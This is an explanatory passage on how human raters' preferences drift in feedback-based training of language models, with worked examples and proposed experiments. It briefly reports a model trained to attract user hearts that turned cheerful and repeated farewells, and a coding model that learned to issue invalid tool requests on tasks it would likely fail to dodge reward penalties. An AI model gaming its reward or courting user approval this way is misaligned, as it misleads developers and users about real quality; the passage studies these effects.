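The pool of raters can change even if no rater's judgment does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied users of Meta's AI assistant who could react to a response with a heart. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were active in the second week. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down rate 10 points higher with 7% lower odds.

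Suppose 70% of one group of users prefer warm replies, and 30% of a second, equally large group do. Half of the second group stays after each round, and the odds of staying are 8% higher in the first group. After ten rounds without newcomers, the first group makes up 59% of the remaining users, and the share of users who prefer warm replies has risen from 50% to 54%. Real differences in heart reactions would probably cause a smaller shift, since only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The study also shows only a correlation, and new users would offset some of the shift.

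Han and colleagues then trained a language model partly to attract hearts. In a live test, users gave 28% more hearts to the version with the strongest incentive to attract them. That version had a more cheerful tone, and too much emphasis on hearts produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users were assigned to versions at random, so the models caused the difference. But the result does not show whether users' tastes changed or whether users with the same tastes simply reacted more often to a warmer model.

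A model can also affect which records a developer keeps. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer, Cursor's coding model, made an invalid request to a tool. Training then led Composer to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never lowered its reward. The researchers fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples. Something similar could happen with comparisons if raters skip the responses they find hardest to judge.

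### Changed judgments may be better ones

Experience with models can also improve raters' judgments. Bai and colleagues expected the quality of their crowdworkers to improve during the project. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A rater who later discovers that such links are often broken may begin to rate those responses lower. The new labels are biased relative to the original raters' reward, but that reward is then a poor target.

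Whether experience helps probably depends on whether raters find out if an answer was correct. Programmers who use Composer often see whether its code runs, while a crowdworker may never learn whether an answer about history was true. Without such feedback, repeated exposure could make raters more comfortable with a model's style but no better at spotting its errors.

The developer must therefore decide whose judgment counts. Son and colleagues relate their method to Carroll et al. (2024), which describes several possible targets when preferences change, including people's initial preferences and their preferences at a chosen later time. The choice depends partly on values, and collecting more comparisons cannot settle it.

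A developer also cannot tell from comparisons alone whether raters' judgments changed because they learned something or because earlier models influenced them. Suppose the share of raters who prefer an answer with links falls from 65% to 50%. Raters may have learned that many links are broken, or they may have become used to a model that rarely gives any. If both explanations imply the same label probabilities for every pair, they fit the data equally well at any sample size. A developer who checks the links can learn more, because raters who know about the problem should mark down mainly the answers with broken links.

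### Measuring the effect of exposure

Relabelling old comparisons can reveal drift. If both returning and new raters do it, it can also help measure the effect of exposure to earlier models. The following invented numbers show the share of raters who prefer the more reassuring reply in the same set of pairs.

| Raters | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the original pool | 50% | – |
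| Original raters who stayed | 53% | 62% |
| New raters, recruited in the same way | – | 54% |

The project's experienced raters now favour reassurance 12 points more than the original pool did. Three of those points come from which raters stayed, since they already differed from the full pool in round 1. The other nine come from changes in those raters' own judgments. New raters favour reassurance four points more than the original pool did, which suggests that wider changes, including the public's use of AI, explain about four of the nine. The remaining five reflect work on the project, which includes exposure to its models, practice and any new instructions.

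Repeating some comparisons within a session would show how often raters change an answer by chance. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, consistent answers don't show that raters mean the same thing by "helpful". Someone who gradually comes to read it as "reassuring" could answer consistently from then on, so a developer should also ask raters how they interpret the criteria.

The returning participants in PRISM-X rated responses from different models than before, so their ratings cannot isolate a change in judgment in this way.

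Random assignment gives better evidence of cause. A developer could randomly assign new raters to work with either an old model or the latest one for two weeks, then have both groups label the same old pairs. With 100 raters per group, 100 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.02 between labels from the same rater, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, giving an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points. With 20 raters per group and 500 labels per rater, the total number of labels would be the same, but the true difference would have to be about 6.6 points to have the same chance of being detected.

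Companies already run much of this experiment. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to the current model or a new one and measured their activity for a week. Asking users from both groups to compare the same pairs afterwards would measure how the choice of model affected their judgments. A third group could receive only facts about the models' typical errors, which would help separate learning from habit.

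Raters with little exposure to AI offer a simpler check, but they may differ from other raters in age, education or interests, so a gap between the two groups is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. They can still limit the accumulation of errors if their preferences match those of the original raters. In the feedback calculation with $a=0.8$ and fits to the latest round, suppose that a share $c$ of each round's labels comes from such raters. The long-run bias is then

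$$\frac{(1-c)\,b}{1-0.8\,(1-c)} .$$

Replacing a fifth of the labels lowers the bias from $5b$ to $2.2b$, and replacing half lowers it to $0.83b$.
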